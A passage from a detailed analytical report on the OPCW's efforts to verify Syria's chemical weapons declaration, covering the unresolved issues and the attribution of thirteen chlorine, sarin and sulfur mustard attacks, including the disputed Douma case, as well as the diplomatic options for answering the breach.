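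These admissions conceded little, because a laboratory's past work on an agent could explain a trace of it without implying that Syria had produced tonnes or filled any bombs. But the Secretariat did not accept that research explained everything. The OPCW reported that in early 2024 the team was still questioning Syrian officials about samples collected between 2019 and 2023. The samples contained signs of possible undeclared research, production, storage or weaponisation (putting an agent into a weapon), involving unknown quantities.

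### The research centre at Barzah

Much of this dispute concerned the Scientific Studies and Research Centre (SSRC), a state institution that did chemical weapons research alongside other work. Because of this mix, Syria could argue over which laboratories worked "primarily" on chemical weapons, and it declared only parts of the centre. In 2016 the Secretariat concluded there was enough scientific and technical evidence to require Syria to declare all the relevant parts.

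That November the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections, with sampling, at two SSRC sites, Barzah and Jamrayah. After the first inspections, in September 2017, Syria declared additional SSRC laboratories and rooms.

During the third round at Barzah, in November 2018, inspectors detected a chemical on Schedule 2, the Convention's list of chemicals that pose a significant risk but may have civilian uses. Al-Bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020) identifies it as ethyl ethylphosphonate. According to laboratory reports, it "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a Schedule 1 chemical, the main compound formed when a warfare agent or close precursor reacts with water.

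"Could be" allows an innocent explanation, and Syria said it would look into the matter. More than five years later, in February 2024, it still had not given the Secretariat enough technical information to close the issue. Inspectors had also seen large quantities of a dual-use chemical (one with civilian and weapons uses) in storage at the SSRC in September 2022, and questions about its origin and use were still open in February 2024.

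The inspections also fell behind schedule. At two rounds a year from 2017, the Secretariat would have completed 16 by the end of 2024, but it had completed 11.

### A production facility that Syria said it had never used

Syria declared that one of its production facilities had never produced or weaponised anything. The Secretariat reviewed everything the team had collected since 2014, and the evidence indicated that Syria had produced nerve agents there, put them into weapons, or both, according to a briefing published by the UN Security Council (2021). The Secretariat demanded that Syria declare what it had made or weaponised at the site, but Syria did not.

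The OPCW has not publicly named the facility. Al-Bab points to two underground sites that the journalist Colum Lynch described in Foreign Policy after reading a confidential report by the team. At Hafir 1, on the outskirts of Damascus, samples contained traces of VX precursors, as well as sarin from equipment used to mix the agent and load it into ballistic missiles. Lynch wrote that Syrian officials responded with "evolving, and often contradictory, explanations".

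The other site, al-Sayed, fits the OPCW's description better. Syria said it had planned to mix sarin and fill munitions there, about 25 miles west of Homs, but had never finished the project. Soil samples contained traces of sarin's main ingredients. Syria first suggested that the equipment had arrived already contaminated from other facilities. Then it said that trucks moving equipment around the country during the war might have carried traces in on their tyres.

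When the inspectors rejected both ideas, Syrian officials remembered a top-secret experiment from a decade earlier. They said it was an attempt to combine sarin and VX in one warhead, which failed and caused a large spill. They had no original documents about it.

The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible. The last one also undermined Syria's original position, because a nerve agent spill at al-Sayed would mean that people had handled nerve agent there.

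### Missing bombs and melted evidence

Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 unfilled chemical bombs to conventional use and had since used or destroyed them. These bombs were separate from the empty munitions it had destroyed in 2013.

Syria's claim could have been true, and bombs that have already exploded are hard to inspect. But Al-Bab's *Chemical weapons in Syria* (2017) reports that inspectors doubted anyone would have gone to the effort and expense of converting the bombs. Syria could not produce even one converted bomb as a sample. In 2017 Üzümcü told Reuters that the OPCW still had no evidence for the claim, so the bombs remained unaccounted for.

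Other physical evidence disappeared while the team was still working on the case. In 2015 Syria had agreed to leave the remains of destroyed munitions and production equipment where they were so the team could examine them. In March 2019 the two sides met in The Hague and drew up a plan for settling each outstanding issue. The team visited several sites the following month and found that the remains had been removed.

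A senior Syrian officer told the team that he had ordered the metal items sent to a nearby smelting company, where they were melted down. His account did not explain why he had broken the agreement. The Secretariat said the loss would reduce the scientific evidence available for resolving the outstanding issues.

On the same trip the team noticed gas cylinders beside a road behind a declared production facility. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been meant to hold chemicals for the production process and that Syria had already declared them. The Secretariat could not confirm this, so it opened another issue.

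### The 2021 strike

The team made a more serious find in samples it took in September 2020 from large storage containers at a declared facility. UN Press reported that they contained a "neat", or undiluted, chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing. Undiluted agent in a storage container was much harder to explain than a trace in soil, which truck tyres could have carried in. Syria offered an explanation, but the Secretariat opened a new issue and planned a mission to investigate.

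The mission did not take place. On 3 June 2021 Fernando Arias, Üzümcü's successor as Director-General, told the Security Council that Damascus had neither replied nor issued visas, according to UN Press. Syria said that on 8 June Israeli missiles hit a military site that housed a former production facility. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) identifies the facility as al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site.

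The OPCW said the facility was connected with an issue it had recently opened. This was probably the issue about the neat agent, because the number of open issues rose by only one that year, from 19 to 20. The Secretariat asked Syria three times between July and September for information about the damage and got no answer.

Syria also said the same strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the April 2018 attack on the town of Douma. The cylinders were important evidence, and inspectors had last examined them in November 2020. The OPCW had wanted to take them to The Hague, but Syria refused to let them leave the country. UN News' *Work still remains on destruction of Syria chemical weapons* reported that the Secretariat had then told Syria not to open, move or alter the cylinders' containers without its written consent.

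The Secretariat had last seen the cylinders about 60 kilometres from where the Israeli missiles fell. Syria decided where to keep them, even though it could not choose Israel's targets. In July 2021, the Secretariat asked Syria why it had moved the cylinders and what was left of them. Syria had still not replied by February 2024.

### Twenty amendments

By December 2024 the Assad government had amended its declaration 20 times, according to UN News (2025). An honest state might also need to correct its paperwork, especially if it joined the Convention in a hurry during a war. What matters is what prompted the corrections. The OPCW says that the first 17 resulted from the Secretariat's work. It has not published the amendments themselves, but its reports and SIPRI's make it possible to match several of Syria's admissions to earlier findings:

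| What came first | What Syria then declared or acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The team's early consultations | A fifth chemical warfare agent |
| Samples indicating five further agents | Research on one of them by July 2016, and on others later |
| Inspections and samples at the SSRC | Additional SSRC laboratories and rooms, in September 2017 |
| The discovery of undeclared equipment at several sites | The equipment, which was then destroyed |
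| Talks about sample results in January 2024 | Research and development at some sites |

Syria also declared or otherwise acknowledged several thousand more chemical munitions and gave details of weapons tests. Leaving out several thousand munitions is harder to explain as an oversight than leaving out a few rooms in a research institute.

The team kept finding new problems despite Syria's amendments. By September 2023 the Secretariat had raised 24 issues, of which four were resolved and 20 were open. The OPCW reported that the total had reached 26 before the change of government in December 2024, with seven resolved and 19 open. Syria could therefore get issues closed when it gave satisfactory answers, but the number still open was the same as in January 2021.

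### The refused visa

By February 2021 the team had held 24 rounds of consultations with Syria. The next round did not take place for more than two and a half years.

The Secretariat proposed to hold it in May 2021. Syria first replied in August, offering dates in October, and then refused a visa to one member of the team. The Secretariat answered that this expert had been to Syria many times over seven years and that Syria had no right to choose the OPCW's staff. It would not send the team without the expert. It offered a short meeting in The Hague instead, but said this could not replace work in Syria.

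Al-Bab links Syria's behaviour to the Conference's decision in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. That may be right, though Syria had already stopped answering the Secretariat's visa requests for its Damascus office on 17 April, four days before the decision. Twice that year the office had no OPCW officer, only UN support staff.

The Secretariat refused to send the team without its lead technical expert, who had listened to Syria's explanations for seven years and was well placed to notice when they changed. If the Secretariat had given way, Syria could have removed any inspector who became too well informed. But the refusal also meant that Syria could stop the consultations by withholding one visa.

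To work around the problem, the Secretariat proposed in May 2022 that Syria send the missing declarations and documents, and in September it supplied a list. Syria agreed, but a year later it had sent nothing that could help close an issue. Smaller teams went to Syria in January and April 2023 but achieved little because they could not hold technical consultations.

Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021 and made no further amendments in the next two years. After the consultations resumed, the total rose to 20. This is good evidence that Syria corrected its declaration mainly when inspectors could press it to do so.

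The twenty-sixth round began in Damascus in January 2024. The team interviewed seven people from the programme and asked again for explanations that were "tangible, scientifically plausible, and verifiable". In February Syria sent information on three of the issues. On 4 December 2024, four days before Assad's government fell, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the team was still trying to clarify all the issues (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2024).

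### Was the file kept open for political reasons?

In September 2026, Russia's representative told the Security Council that the Secretariat had spent more than ten years politicising the declaration and dragging out the process to put pressure on Damascus (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The representative argued that the issues could have been resolved much earlier if the Secretariat had acted in good faith.

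Assad's government had also attacked the OPCW's motives. *Identical letters dated 21 June 2021 from the Permanent Representative* (Syria's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, 2021) called Arias's briefing to the Security Council that month surprising and disturbing, and compared the occasion to the Council's meeting before the invasion of Iraq.

The complaint has some merit. The OPCW said in 2023 that several of the open issues needed only minor action, such as a document or a declaration. The list of issues also grew as the team worked, so Syria could fairly say that answering one question tended to produce another. And no government can prove that nothing is hidden on its territory.

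The Secretariat answered that the remaining issues were serious and that Syria had the means to resolve them. It was concerned about the hundreds of tonnes of chemicals and thousands of munitions whose fate it could not verify. If the Secretariat was keeping the minor issues open for political ends, Syria could have exposed this by sending the documents on the September 2022 list, but it did not send them.

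Üzümcü was careful not to accuse Syria of more than he could prove. In 2017 he told Reuters that there were gaps and inconsistencies, but that he was "not able to say that there was a violation". Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, thought he should have put more pressure on Syria.

The Security Council remained divided. In July 2023, according to UN Press, a few members again called for fewer meetings on the subject, while Britain said the failure to verify the programme's destruction was "entirely the responsibility of the Syrian authorities". Later evidence favours the British view. In June 2026 Syria's new government declared another production facility and more chemical munitions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only technicalities had been outstanding.

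Russia still doubts that the recent finds belonged to Assad's programme, and points out that armed groups held much of Syria during the war. Syria's former government made a similar argument in many of the more than 200 diplomatic notes it sent to the OPCW, alleging that armed groups were storing chemicals or planning to stage attacks. The Secretariat checked these claims against the attacks it was investigating and never found a connection between them. Some armed groups did have chemical weapons, and Islamic State used sulfur mustard. But armed groups are a poor explanation for a neat warfare agent in storage containers at a facility the government had declared.

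## Establishing who carried out the chemical attacks

In April 2014, while the declared chemicals were still being moved to Latakia, people in opposition-held towns reported that helicopters were dropping chlorine on them. On 29 April, less than three weeks after he decided to send experts to test Syria's declaration, Üzümcü announced a separate Fact-Finding Mission to investigate these reports.

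### Who investigated what

Investigators had to find out whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon and, if so, who. Chemists and doctors can often use samples and medical records to establish whether it happened. To identify the attacker, and so accuse a government or an armed group of a war crime, investigators also need to know which aircraft were flying, who held the surrounding ground and what kind of munition landed.

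Governments found it much easier to agree on an inquiry that did not assign blame. Syria accepted the Fact-Finding Mission, which had no mandate to identify those responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify them. Its mandate ended in November 2017, and in June 2018 the OPCW's member states gave the task to the Technical Secretariat, which set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

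| | Fact-Finding Mission | Joint Investigative Mechanism | Investigation and Identification Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created under | OPCW Director-General, 2014 | UN Security Council, 2015 | Conference, 2018 |
| Question | Did anyone use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Who used it? | Who used it? |
| Cases | Allegations it finds credible | Cases where the Fact-Finding Mission found use or likely use | The same, unless the Mechanism had already reached a conclusion |
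| Standard | Degrees of likelihood, such as "very likely"; later "reasonable grounds" | At least "sufficient" credible and reliable evidence | "Reasonable grounds" |

The Fact-Finding Mission interviewed witnesses, reviewed medical records and sent samples to OPCW-approved laboratories, but it often could not reach the places it was investigating. In May 2014 a bomb struck its lead vehicle on the way to the town of Kafr Zeita, and gunmen detained some of its members. Later that year it interviewed 37 witnesses at a safe location outside Syria. For many attacks it relied on samples that other people had collected, so the OPCW could confirm how they were handled only after it received them.

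The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism describes its methods in its *Seventh report* (2017). For each case, its investigators listed possible scenarios, including those proposed by governments, and gathered evidence on each. A three-member panel then required independent sources to corroborate every significant point. The investigators also looked for circular reporting, in which several accounts repeat a single source. The panel was fairly cautious, naming a responsible party in four of the nine cases it began with, which are listed by the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2016).

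The Investigation and Identification Team requires enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved, according to its first report (OPCW, 2020). The International Criminal Court uses similar wording for arrest warrants but requires considerably more for a conviction. The Team is not a court, and it cannot compel anyone to give evidence or formally rule that a state has broken the Convention.

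Dividing the investigations between two teams made them slow. A helicopter dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission reported on the attack in early 2022, and the Investigation and Identification Team named those responsible in January 2026.

### Thirteen attacks

The Joint Investigative Mechanism named those responsible for six attacks, which SIPRI lists. The Investigation and Identification Team has named those responsible for seven more in five reports. All thirteen attacks took place after Syria joined the Convention.

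| Date | Place | Agent | Casualties | Party named | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | 3 dead | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | 6 dead | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Dozens affected | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Sulfur mustard | Probably 1 infant dead; at least 2 others exposed | Islamic State | Mechanism |
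| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Sulfur mustard | 11 injured | Islamic State | Team |
| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Sulfur mustard | 2 injured, possibly more | Islamic State | Mechanism |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | 35 injured, dozens more affected | Syrian government | Team |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | At least 16 affected | Syrian government | Team |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Up to 3 dead, at least 32 injured | Syrian government | Team |
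| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | At least 60 affected | Syrian government | Team |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | About 100 reported dead | Syrian government | Mechanism |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | 12 affected | Syrian government | Team |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | 43 dead, dozens more affected | Syrian government | Team |

The investigators held the government responsible for ten attacks and Islamic State for three. They also took up complaints from Damascus. OPCW (2016) describes two deployments to investigate an alleged gas attack in Aleppo at Syria's request. The Umm Hawsh case began with a Syrian diplomatic note. The Mechanism's experts calculated that the mortar shells used there had a range of only one to two kilometres and had probably come from the east or south-east. Islamic State held positions east of the village, so the panel named it as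 responsible.

The table omits many of the chemical attacks in Syria. By June 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents. The Investigation and Identification Team set aside the six that the Mechanism had resolved and chose nine of the other 33 to begin with, favouring severe attacks with good evidence. It has reported on six of those nine, plus Kafr Zeita, which it added later. If an incident is missing from the table, that doesn't mean investigators cleared anyone of it.

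### Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017

Early on 4 April 2017, sarin spread through part of Khan Shaykhun, a small town in Idlib province that was then outside government control. The Trench gives the reported death toll as around 100, and other counts are somewhat lower.

The Director-General decided against a visit to Khan Shaykhun (OPCW, 2017), so the Fact-Finding Mission worked from interviews, autopsy records and samples. It concluded that sarin or a very similar substance had poisoned the victims. According to an OPCW statement republished in SCM's *OPCW Fact-Finding Mission Confirms Use of Chemical Weapons in Khan Shaykhun* (2017), some of the samples came from the Syrian government. This makes it much harder to argue that opposition groups had faked the chemical evidence.

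Al-Bab (2017) reported that by July Syria accepted that sarin had been present, and the dispute was now about how it had got there. Al-Bab argued that a conventional bomb hitting a rebel store of sarin would not have caused effects like those in the town. Russia favoured another theory, that someone had set off a device on the ground to incriminate the government.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism did not visit the crater either. Someone had disturbed it and then filled it with concrete, and Nusra Front, a listed terrorist group, controlled the town. The panel decided that the danger outweighed what a visit could still reveal. Its investigators interviewed residents, doctors, rescuers and rebel commanders, and visited Shayrat airbase, where they questioned personnel. Forensic institutes examined more than 250 videos and photographs for this case and Umm Hawsh combined.

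The Mechanism placed Syrian aircraft near the town between 6:30 and 7:00, when people began to fall ill. Its experts judged that the crater was made by a bomb falling at high speed, and the number of victims suggested a large release. The sarin had most likely been made with precursor from Syria's stockpile. The panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. Its head, Edmond Mulet, presented the findings to the Security Council on 7 November, according to SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

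The Mechanism also disclosed irregularities in the hospital records. They recorded 57 patients as admitted before the attack, some of them to hospitals too far away to reach in time. The investigators could not rule out an attempt at staging, but they thought poor record-keeping in the chaos could also explain the entries. The panel decided that the irregularities did not undermine its conclusion. That seems reasonable, because wrong admission times would not explain the crater, the aircraft or the composition of the sarin.

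A letter defending Syria, circulated by the United Nations (2017), objected that Western governments had blamed Damascus before anyone had investigated. Those governments did reach their conclusion early, but the Mechanism made its own inquiries over several months, and its findings must be judged on the evidence it gathered.

### Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017

The Fact-Finding Mission was collecting evidence about Khan Shaykhun when its staff heard about two earlier sarin attacks in Ltamenah, about 15 kilometres away. The first, on 24 March, is the earliest use of sarin after Syria's accession that the Mission established.

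Armed groups had just advanced to within five kilometres of Hama city and could fire rockets at its airbase. Ltamenah was one of their supply hubs. The government therefore had a military reason to attack the town, though the Investigation and Identification Team acknowledged that the armed groups also had a reason to stage a chemical attack and blame the government.

On 24 March a bomb landed in farmland south of the town at about 6:00. People who had lived through many air strikes said it sounded different from an ordinary bomb. At least 16 people needed hospital treatment, with symptoms including pinpoint pupils and difficulty breathing. Six days later, at about the same hour, another bomb fell nearby and affected at least 60 people, many of whom had been sheltering in caves.

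Local aircraft spotters helped identify the attacker. On 30 March their network tracked an Su-22 warplane, codenamed "Quds 1", from Shayrat to Ltamenah. Other sources recorded an Su-22 taking off at 5:36 and landing at 6:03, which fitted the distance and the time of the explosion. Only the Syrian air force flew this type of aircraft in that part of the war. The Team also obtained flight data showing that no US-led coalition aircraft were in the area on any of the three days.

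Specialists concluded that the bomb fragments from the attacks probably came from the M4000, a chemical bomb that Syria had designed and built. Syria had declared that by 1 November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000s or converted and used them as conventional weapons. This was part of its account of the 2,000 converted bombs, which the Declaration Assessment Team had never managed to verify. If the specialists were right, Syria still had at least two M4000s in March 2017.

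The Team seriously considered whether the attack had been staged, and acknowledged that someone with the right amount of explosive could have made a similar crater on the ground. The fragments were harder to fake. Two filling plugs from the second bomb were still intact, and technicians had considerable difficulty opening them. Laboratories found chemicals associated with Syrian sarin inside the plugs. The bomb's fuze also appeared to have worked normally on impact.

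The Team then asked whether rebels could have collected contaminated fragments from an old Syrian test range. It found only one range where this might have been possible, and could not confirm that any armed group had captured it. The Team also had information that Syria had tested the M4000 with sulfur mustard rather than sarin. The attack of 24 March also received little publicity, which would be odd if someone had gone to so much trouble to stage it.

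At about 15:00 on 25 March, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital built into a cave. The cylinder broke through the roof and released gas while a surgeon was operating. He died a few hours later. A forensic institute estimated the hole in the roof at about 60 centimetres across, wide enough for the 38-centimetre cylinder.

The medical evidence for chlorine was weaker. An independent expert could not conclude with high confidence from the patients' records alone that chlorine had caused their symptoms. The Team relied instead on combined evidence from witnesses, flight reports, damage and soil samples. Chloride levels were higher near the cylinders than 50 or 150 metres away, which a release from the cylinders would explain.

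The Team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force carried out all three attacks. It believed that such operations required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish who gave them. Syria refused to meet the Team or let it into the country, though the Team says it drew no conclusions from this.

It also had reports from several sources that on 21 March senior Republican Guard officers had ordered former members of Branch 450, the unit that once stored and filled chemical weapons, to prepare items for the defence of Hama. According to other information, Syria was keeping sarin precursors at a site in Homs province that month. The published report does not identify the sources, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable they were. If the information was correct, Syria had a working store of precursors more than two years after the Cape Ray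 finished its work.

### Matching the sarin to Syria's stockpile

A batch of sarin contains impurities that depend on the production route and the raw materials, and it leaves further chemical traces as it breaks down. Together these form a profile that chemists can compare with samples of known origin.

Investigators could compare samples from Khan Shaykhun with DF, the main sarin precursor, because the OPCW had kept some of what Syria surrendered in 2014. Analysts found an impurity containing phosphorus and fluorine in both. The Joint Investigative Mechanism treated this impurity as a "marker chemical" for DF from Syria's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*.

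The analysts also found signs of hexamine, which Syria used in its binary sarin. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* notes that binary weapons are not unique to Syria. Hexamine is also an ordinary industrial chemical, so it would prove little alone, but finding it with sarin and the marker impurity is much stronger evidence.

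The Investigation and Identification Team had a more thorough comparison done for Ltamenah. Three laboratories analysed five samples of DF from the Syrian stockpile. One laboratory then ran controlled tests to find the profile of sarin made from two of these samples, and tested its own DF for comparison. The results correlated strongly with the chemicals found at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The Team knew of no other state or group that had made sarin of this type.

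This is good evidence that the sarin came from Syria's programme. It does not mean that someone used the declared DF itself, because the Cape Ray's crew had neutralised that in 2014. There are three realistic explanations for the match:

- Syria held back some DF when it declared the rest.
- Syria made more after 2013 by the same route.
- Someone stole DF or finished sarin from Syria before the stockpile left the country.

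If Syria held DF back, its declaration was false from the start, whereas making more would have been a later breach of the Convention. Theft would be the most favourable explanation for the government, but Syria repeatedly said that it had always kept its stockpile under full control, and the Team found no evidence that it had lost any. Chemical analysis alone can't establish which explanation is correct. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council concluded in July 2020 that the attacks showed the earlier declaration and destruction had not covered the whole programme.

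The chemistry also cannot identify the pilot or the person who gave the order, so investigators needed the flight records and bomb fragments as well to establish responsibility. Transparency is also limited, because the Team's detailed analysis is in a classified annex that all member states can read but independent chemists cannot. Governments hostile to the finding, including Russia's, therefore had access to the data, but the public has to rely largely on the Team's summary.

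### Why chlorine escapes a stockpile declaration

Investigators attributed ten attacks to the government, and seven of them involved chlorine. Even a perfect account of Syria's sarin and mustard would not have revealed the means to carry out those seven.

The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so a state does not have to declare the chlorine it keeps for water treatment or industry as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is also not on any of the Convention's Schedules. In 2015 the Security Council confirmed that using chlorine as a weapon in Syria violated Resolution 2118, and that any such use by the Syrian government would also violate the Convention.

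A government that sets chlorine aside for attacks is legally required to declare it, but inspectors have little to check. Destroying a country's chlorine would shut down its waterworks, and a cylinder that an air force means to drop may look exactly like one awaiting delivery to a factory. Inspectors can see the intention only once someone modifies or uses the cylinder. The cylinder that hit the Ltamenah hospital had marks consistent with a steel frame for dropping it from a helicopter. A waterworks has no use for such a frame, but an army can fit one shortly before an attack.

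Chlorine is also harder to trace than sarin. The Investigation and Identification Team acknowledged that no single chemical proves both the release of chlorine gas and its source. Chlorine had no equivalent of the marker found in Syria's DF.

The Kafr Zeita investigation shows how much other evidence can make up for this. The Fact-Finding Mission had already concluded that an industrial chlorine cylinder was used as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped the cylinder on 1 October 2016 (OPCW, 2026). It hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital, and the gas spread along the valley. The helicopter had flown from Hama airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit.

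To reach this conclusion, the Team assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. Laboratories examined the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017, for corrosion inside it, the condition of its brass valve and a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint. This was the first investigation in which Syria cooperated with the Team. The new authorities gave it full access to the country and supplied documents. The Team found no concrete evidence for the old government's version of events.

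In March 2026 the OPCW corrected the report's table of markings on the cylinder. The correction, OPCW (2026), added a note that industrial gas cylinders have multiple uses and called for care in reading the markings. A serial number may help to trace where a cylinder came from, but the company that made or filled it may not have known where it would end up.

More findings may follow. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that it was still investigating chemical attacks, although fighting and unrest in the region had forced it to postpone interviews and site visits until June.

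### The dispute over Douma

The most contested case is the attack on Douma, a besieged town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Investigators found one yellow cylinder on the roof of an apartment building where many people had died, and another on a bed in a second building. The Fact-Finding Mission reached Damascus a week after the attack but did not get into Douma until 21 April. By then, government and Russian forces controlled the town.

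In its final report in March 2019, the Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. It found no nerve agent. Russia rejected the report and said rescue workers from the White Helmets, a civil defence group in opposition areas, had staged the scene. In April 2018, Russia had brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague who said there had been no chemical attack.

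Two OPCW inspectors also disagreed with the Mission's conclusions, and their objections became public through leaks in 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had argued in an assessment that both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other inspector had complained in June 2018 that managers were making misleading edits to an interim report. He pointed to the very low concentrations of chlorinated chemicals in the samples and to symptoms that he thought did not fit chlorine. Toxicologists the Mission consulted that month had raised similar doubts about the symptoms.

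The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. Arias said Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played only a minor supporting role. The other inspector had belonged to the Mission but had never gone to Douma, and he left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis was complete. Arias said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

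This explained why the OPCW gave the inspectors' opinions less weight, but it did not answer their technical objections, including the one about a hole in a roof. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, was among those who later urged Arias to give the inspectors a hearing.

The Investigation and Identification Team gave a better answer in January 2023. It commissioned new computer models of the impacts and the spread of the gas, reviewed 66 witness statements and considered data on 70 samples. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that the one on the apartment building had killed 43 people. Its toxicologists considered the victims' rapid collapse consistent with a very high concentration of chlorine. The Team also examined the theory that someone had staged the attack and found no concrete evidence for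 it.

The Team belonged to the same Secretariat that the dissenters had criticised, so it was not fully independent. But it tested the disputed points with new analyses and outside experts, and its explanation accounts for the cylinders, the damage and the deaths together. Anyone claiming that the attack was staged would also have to explain how 43 people died in that building. After Assad fell, medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that his officials had pressured them to deny the attack when they spoke to the OPCW's investigators.

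## Choosing a response to a proven breach

By late 2016 the Joint Investigative Mechanism had blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks, and the Secretariat had reported serious gaps in Syria's declaration. Other governments had to decide how to treat a member that had broken the Convention's most basic rule. They could keep talking to Syria, request a challenge inspection, penalise it through the OPCW, seek measures from the Security Council, impose their own sanctions, prosecute the people responsible or use force. Over the following years they tried all of these except the challenge inspection, which the Convention's drafters had created for this kind of suspicion.

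### More consultation

Talking to Syria took few resources, kept inspectors in the country and produced some results. In May 2014 inspectors visited an SSRC laboratory in Damascus. A Syrian general there denied that anyone was developing chemical weapons, and a slide presentation described research on cancer and pesticides. The inspectors were sceptical and urged Syria to declare all its research sites. According to The Times of Israel's *Assad did not give up entire chemical weapons arsenal*, Syria added the centre to its list that October, which gave inspectors the right to examine it. Consultation was still settling a few issues in late 2020. The United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete* reports that one round closed three issues and left 19 open.

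The OPCW had long relied on this approach. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the organisation treated late declarations and missing laws as problems to help with, and didn't call them "non-compliance" to avoid causing political ill will. That works for a government that wants to comply but lacks staff or expertise. Syria had joined to avoid air strikes, and advice on the rules would do little to change the behaviour of a government that understood them and was hiding weapons.

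Syria could also stop the talks whenever it chose, as it did over the lead expert's visa. Its foreign minister accepted that letters could not replace in-person consultations but would not drop his objection to the expert, according to a meeting record published by the UN Security Council (2022).

### Why no government requested a challenge inspection

At first, governments were afraid of disrupting the removal of the declared chemicals. US officials told Entous and Bendavid of The Wall Street Journal in 2015 that demanding more access might have ended Syria's cooperation. Thomas Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, said he took no satisfaction in chlorine bombs killing a handful of people at a time instead of thousands, but that the most dangerous weapons were out of Assad's hands. Robert Ford, a former US ambassador to Syria, wanted more intrusive inspections.

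The inspectors, who relied on the Syrian government for their security, had similar worries. The Times of Israel reports that they visited only declared sites, with 48 hours' notice, unless Syria invited them elsewhere. One inspector said that if the team antagonised its hosts, it "would lose all access to all sites".

This was a good reason for caution in early 2014, when most of the 1,300 tonnes were still in Syria. It became much weaker that June, when the last load left by ship.

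Governments also needed to know where to look. The CIA believed Syria's account of its stockpile in 2013 and did not conclude until mid-2015 that there was growing evidence of hidden chemicals. Even then, it could believe that a cache existed without knowing which building it was in.

Trapp, who advised the Convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years at the Secretariat, gives another explanation. Nobody had ever requested a challenge inspection, and governments seem to have feared the political risk of going first. An inspection that went badly could also damage the procedure.

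He also points out that no government used the easier route created in September 2013, which was to name an undeclared site for the Secretariat to inspect. If the Convention's formal procedure had been the main obstacle, governments would probably have tried this at least once. They never did, which suggests they were more worried about confronting Syria or revealing what they knew.

Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's argument for finally making a request, considers the main objections:

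| Objection | Greengarden's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The Council might block the request. | Blocking takes 31 of 41 votes, and at least 12 members had condemned Syria and backed the 2018 strikes. | Well. Eleven members are enough to prevent a block. |
| Syria might demand an inspection in return. | Several states could make the request together, and the Council would block a frivolous reply. | Partly. The Council's 2020 decision against Syria won 29 votes, two short of the number needed to block an inspection. |
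| The request would expose intelligence sources. | Thousands of public videos show the attacks. | Poorly. A video shows where gas landed, but the request must specify the site to inspect. |
| Inspectors might find nothing, and Syria would claim innocence. | A government can request as many inspections as it likes. | Partly. Each failure would make the next request harder to defend. |

Greengarden concedes that Syria might refuse to let the team in. A refusal would be illegal, but it could show other governments that a state can ignore a challenge inspection without being punished.

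A team that did get in might still arrive too late. Syria would have at least 12 hours' warning before the team landed, and up to 12 more before it had to start recording the vehicles leaving the site. It could then dispute the boundary of the inspection for several days. A truck can carry away a few bombs in the first hour, but cleaning up a production plant takes much longer.

Even so, this was far less warning than Syria got before the first inspection at Barzah. The Secretariat announced that visit on 19 January 2017. Syria asked for a delay on security grounds, and the inspectors arrived on 25 February but did not see every area.

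Never making such a request also had a downside. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led Assad's government to think it could keep and use some chemical weapons without much risk, though no one can confirm what Assad was thinking. By the time investigators had established the use of sarin, governments had less cooperation left to protect, so the case for one well-chosen inspection request was strong, provided that someone could name a site.

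### Deadlock in the Security Council

The Security Council had the most powerful options, since it could authorise force or oblige every country to impose sanctions. But resolution 2118 had left the choice of measures to a later decision, which Russia, Assad's ally, could veto.

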